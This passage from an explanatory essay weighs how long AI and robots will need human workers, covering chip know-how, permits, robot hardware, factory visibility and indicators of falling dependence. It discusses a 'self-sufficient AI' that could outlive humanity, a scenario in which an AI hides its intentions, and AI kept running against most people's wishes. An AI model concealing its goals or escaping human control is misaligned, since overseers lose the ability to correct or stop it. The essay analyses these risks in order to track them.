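Chip production is probably the strongest barrier at present. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. Binder treats chips as a small share of output, which is true by value, but the method assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the number of chips, which fails if nobody can operate the second factory. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that companies have a strong reason to train AI on this operating knowledge, because chip supply limits their growth.

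Governments could also refuse permits. Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-out but not end it, because a state that banned the robots would lose the profits to other states. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* introduces an interview with Binder about why competition makes restraint unstable. This argument is less convincing for the early years, when a few governments could restrict the supply of advanced chips.

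In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments agree to limit robot and computer production to "only" fourfold growth a year, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*. The United States is allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. By Binder's figures, a robot that cost $230,000 including its permit would still pay for itself in about 46 weeks. The price alone would therefore not deter buyers, and the governments would have to enforce the cap. Even under this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

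Payment matters most at the beginning, when a robot maker still buys steel and gearboxes from outside and a bank can stop the next delivery by freezing its account. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy gets through this stage with trillions of dollars from investors, and it trades with people until it has its own mines and power stations. Consumers are less essential than they seem, because in Binder's fastest-growing economy the main customers for machines are firms that build more machines. But those firms still have owners, who would have to keep choosing growth over income.

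### How long robots will need people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone that would require overcoming all these barriers. The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could survive and keep growing after every human had died. In January 2026, Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years. In a later debate with Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she considers it more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years, and thinks it may never happen.

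Lee's doubts are mostly about robots' bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is not worth buying. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well. The company has since grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. For most factory jobs, he expects a cheap specialised robot to do 90% of the work while a person brings the parts.

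The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. Neuromeka's motor cell is a specialised robot that needs a person to load it every 12 to 15 minutes. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They consider the trend unreliable because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The robot foundation models that Kube and colleagues assessed met only a fraction of the criteria for industrial use.

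Cotra replies that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, in which case better AI would quickly make existing hardware useful. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with a two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch, and that people have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Neuromeka's engineers collected their training data by steering the robot remotely, which shows that its arm and gripper were already good enough to insert the cables. Kube and colleagues say that control, rather than movement hardware, increasingly limits robots that work beside people.

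These replies answer the objection about robot hands fairly well, but the one about durability less well. A remote-controlled arm shows that a machine can do a job, but not that it can keep doing it for ten years without a technician. Lee concedes that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them.

### A factory nobody sees and an industry nobody can stop

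An industry that supplied all its own needs would be very hard to hide. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres) of factory space and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. A secret workshop could make a few hundred robots, but it would have to buy gearboxes, chips and electricity from suppliers who keep records.

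None of these arguments depends on a secret factory. In *AI 2027*, everyone can see the zones, and only the AI's intentions are hidden. Binder describes an industry that its owners and rulers may still control, while other citizens lose the leverage they had as taxpayers and soldiers. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether one country could openly outgrow the rest of the world. Cotra asks whether AI could do without people, openly or in secret. She also considers a second route, in which highly capable AI designs tiny self-replicating machines. That route might be easier to conceal, but it depends on technology that nobody has.

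An automated industry could become too expensive to stop even if everyone could see it. Suppose automated plants produce 1% of a country's output and double their production every year while everything else stays the same. They would produce about 24% of output after five years, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. A government that closed them in the first year would lose 1–2% of the country's output, but one that waited seven years would lose more than half. Competition would also discourage a pause, because a country that stopped expanding for two years would end up with a quarter of the automated production of a rival that had started level with it and kept going.

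People could lose the knowledge needed to intervene well before robots replaced them. Lee thinks a society in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He doubts people would accept it. Such workers could still stop production by walking out, but they might not be able to restart it without the AI, or know which hospital or waterworks needed the part they had stopped making.

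### Signs that dependence on people is falling

Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI, from mines to chip plants, and count the people needed to keep AI running. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough to keep AI running against everyone else's wishes.

The number of robots sold is a poor substitute for that count, because a robot may still need a person beside it. Better signs would be humanoids that companies buy for ordinary work, longer intervals between human repairs, and robots that build and maintain gearbox factories as well as assemble other robots. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose quickly while their cost and repair needs fell. If robotics advanced rapidly but few humanoids appeared, he would see that as a sign that people remained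 essential. Cotra would care less about the type of robot than about whether machines of any kind were taking over tasks in chip and power plants.

People could become more dependent on AI while AI still depends on millions of workers, so the two should be measured separately. A plant could test its own dependence by switching off its planning software for a week and seeing whether the staff can keep production going.
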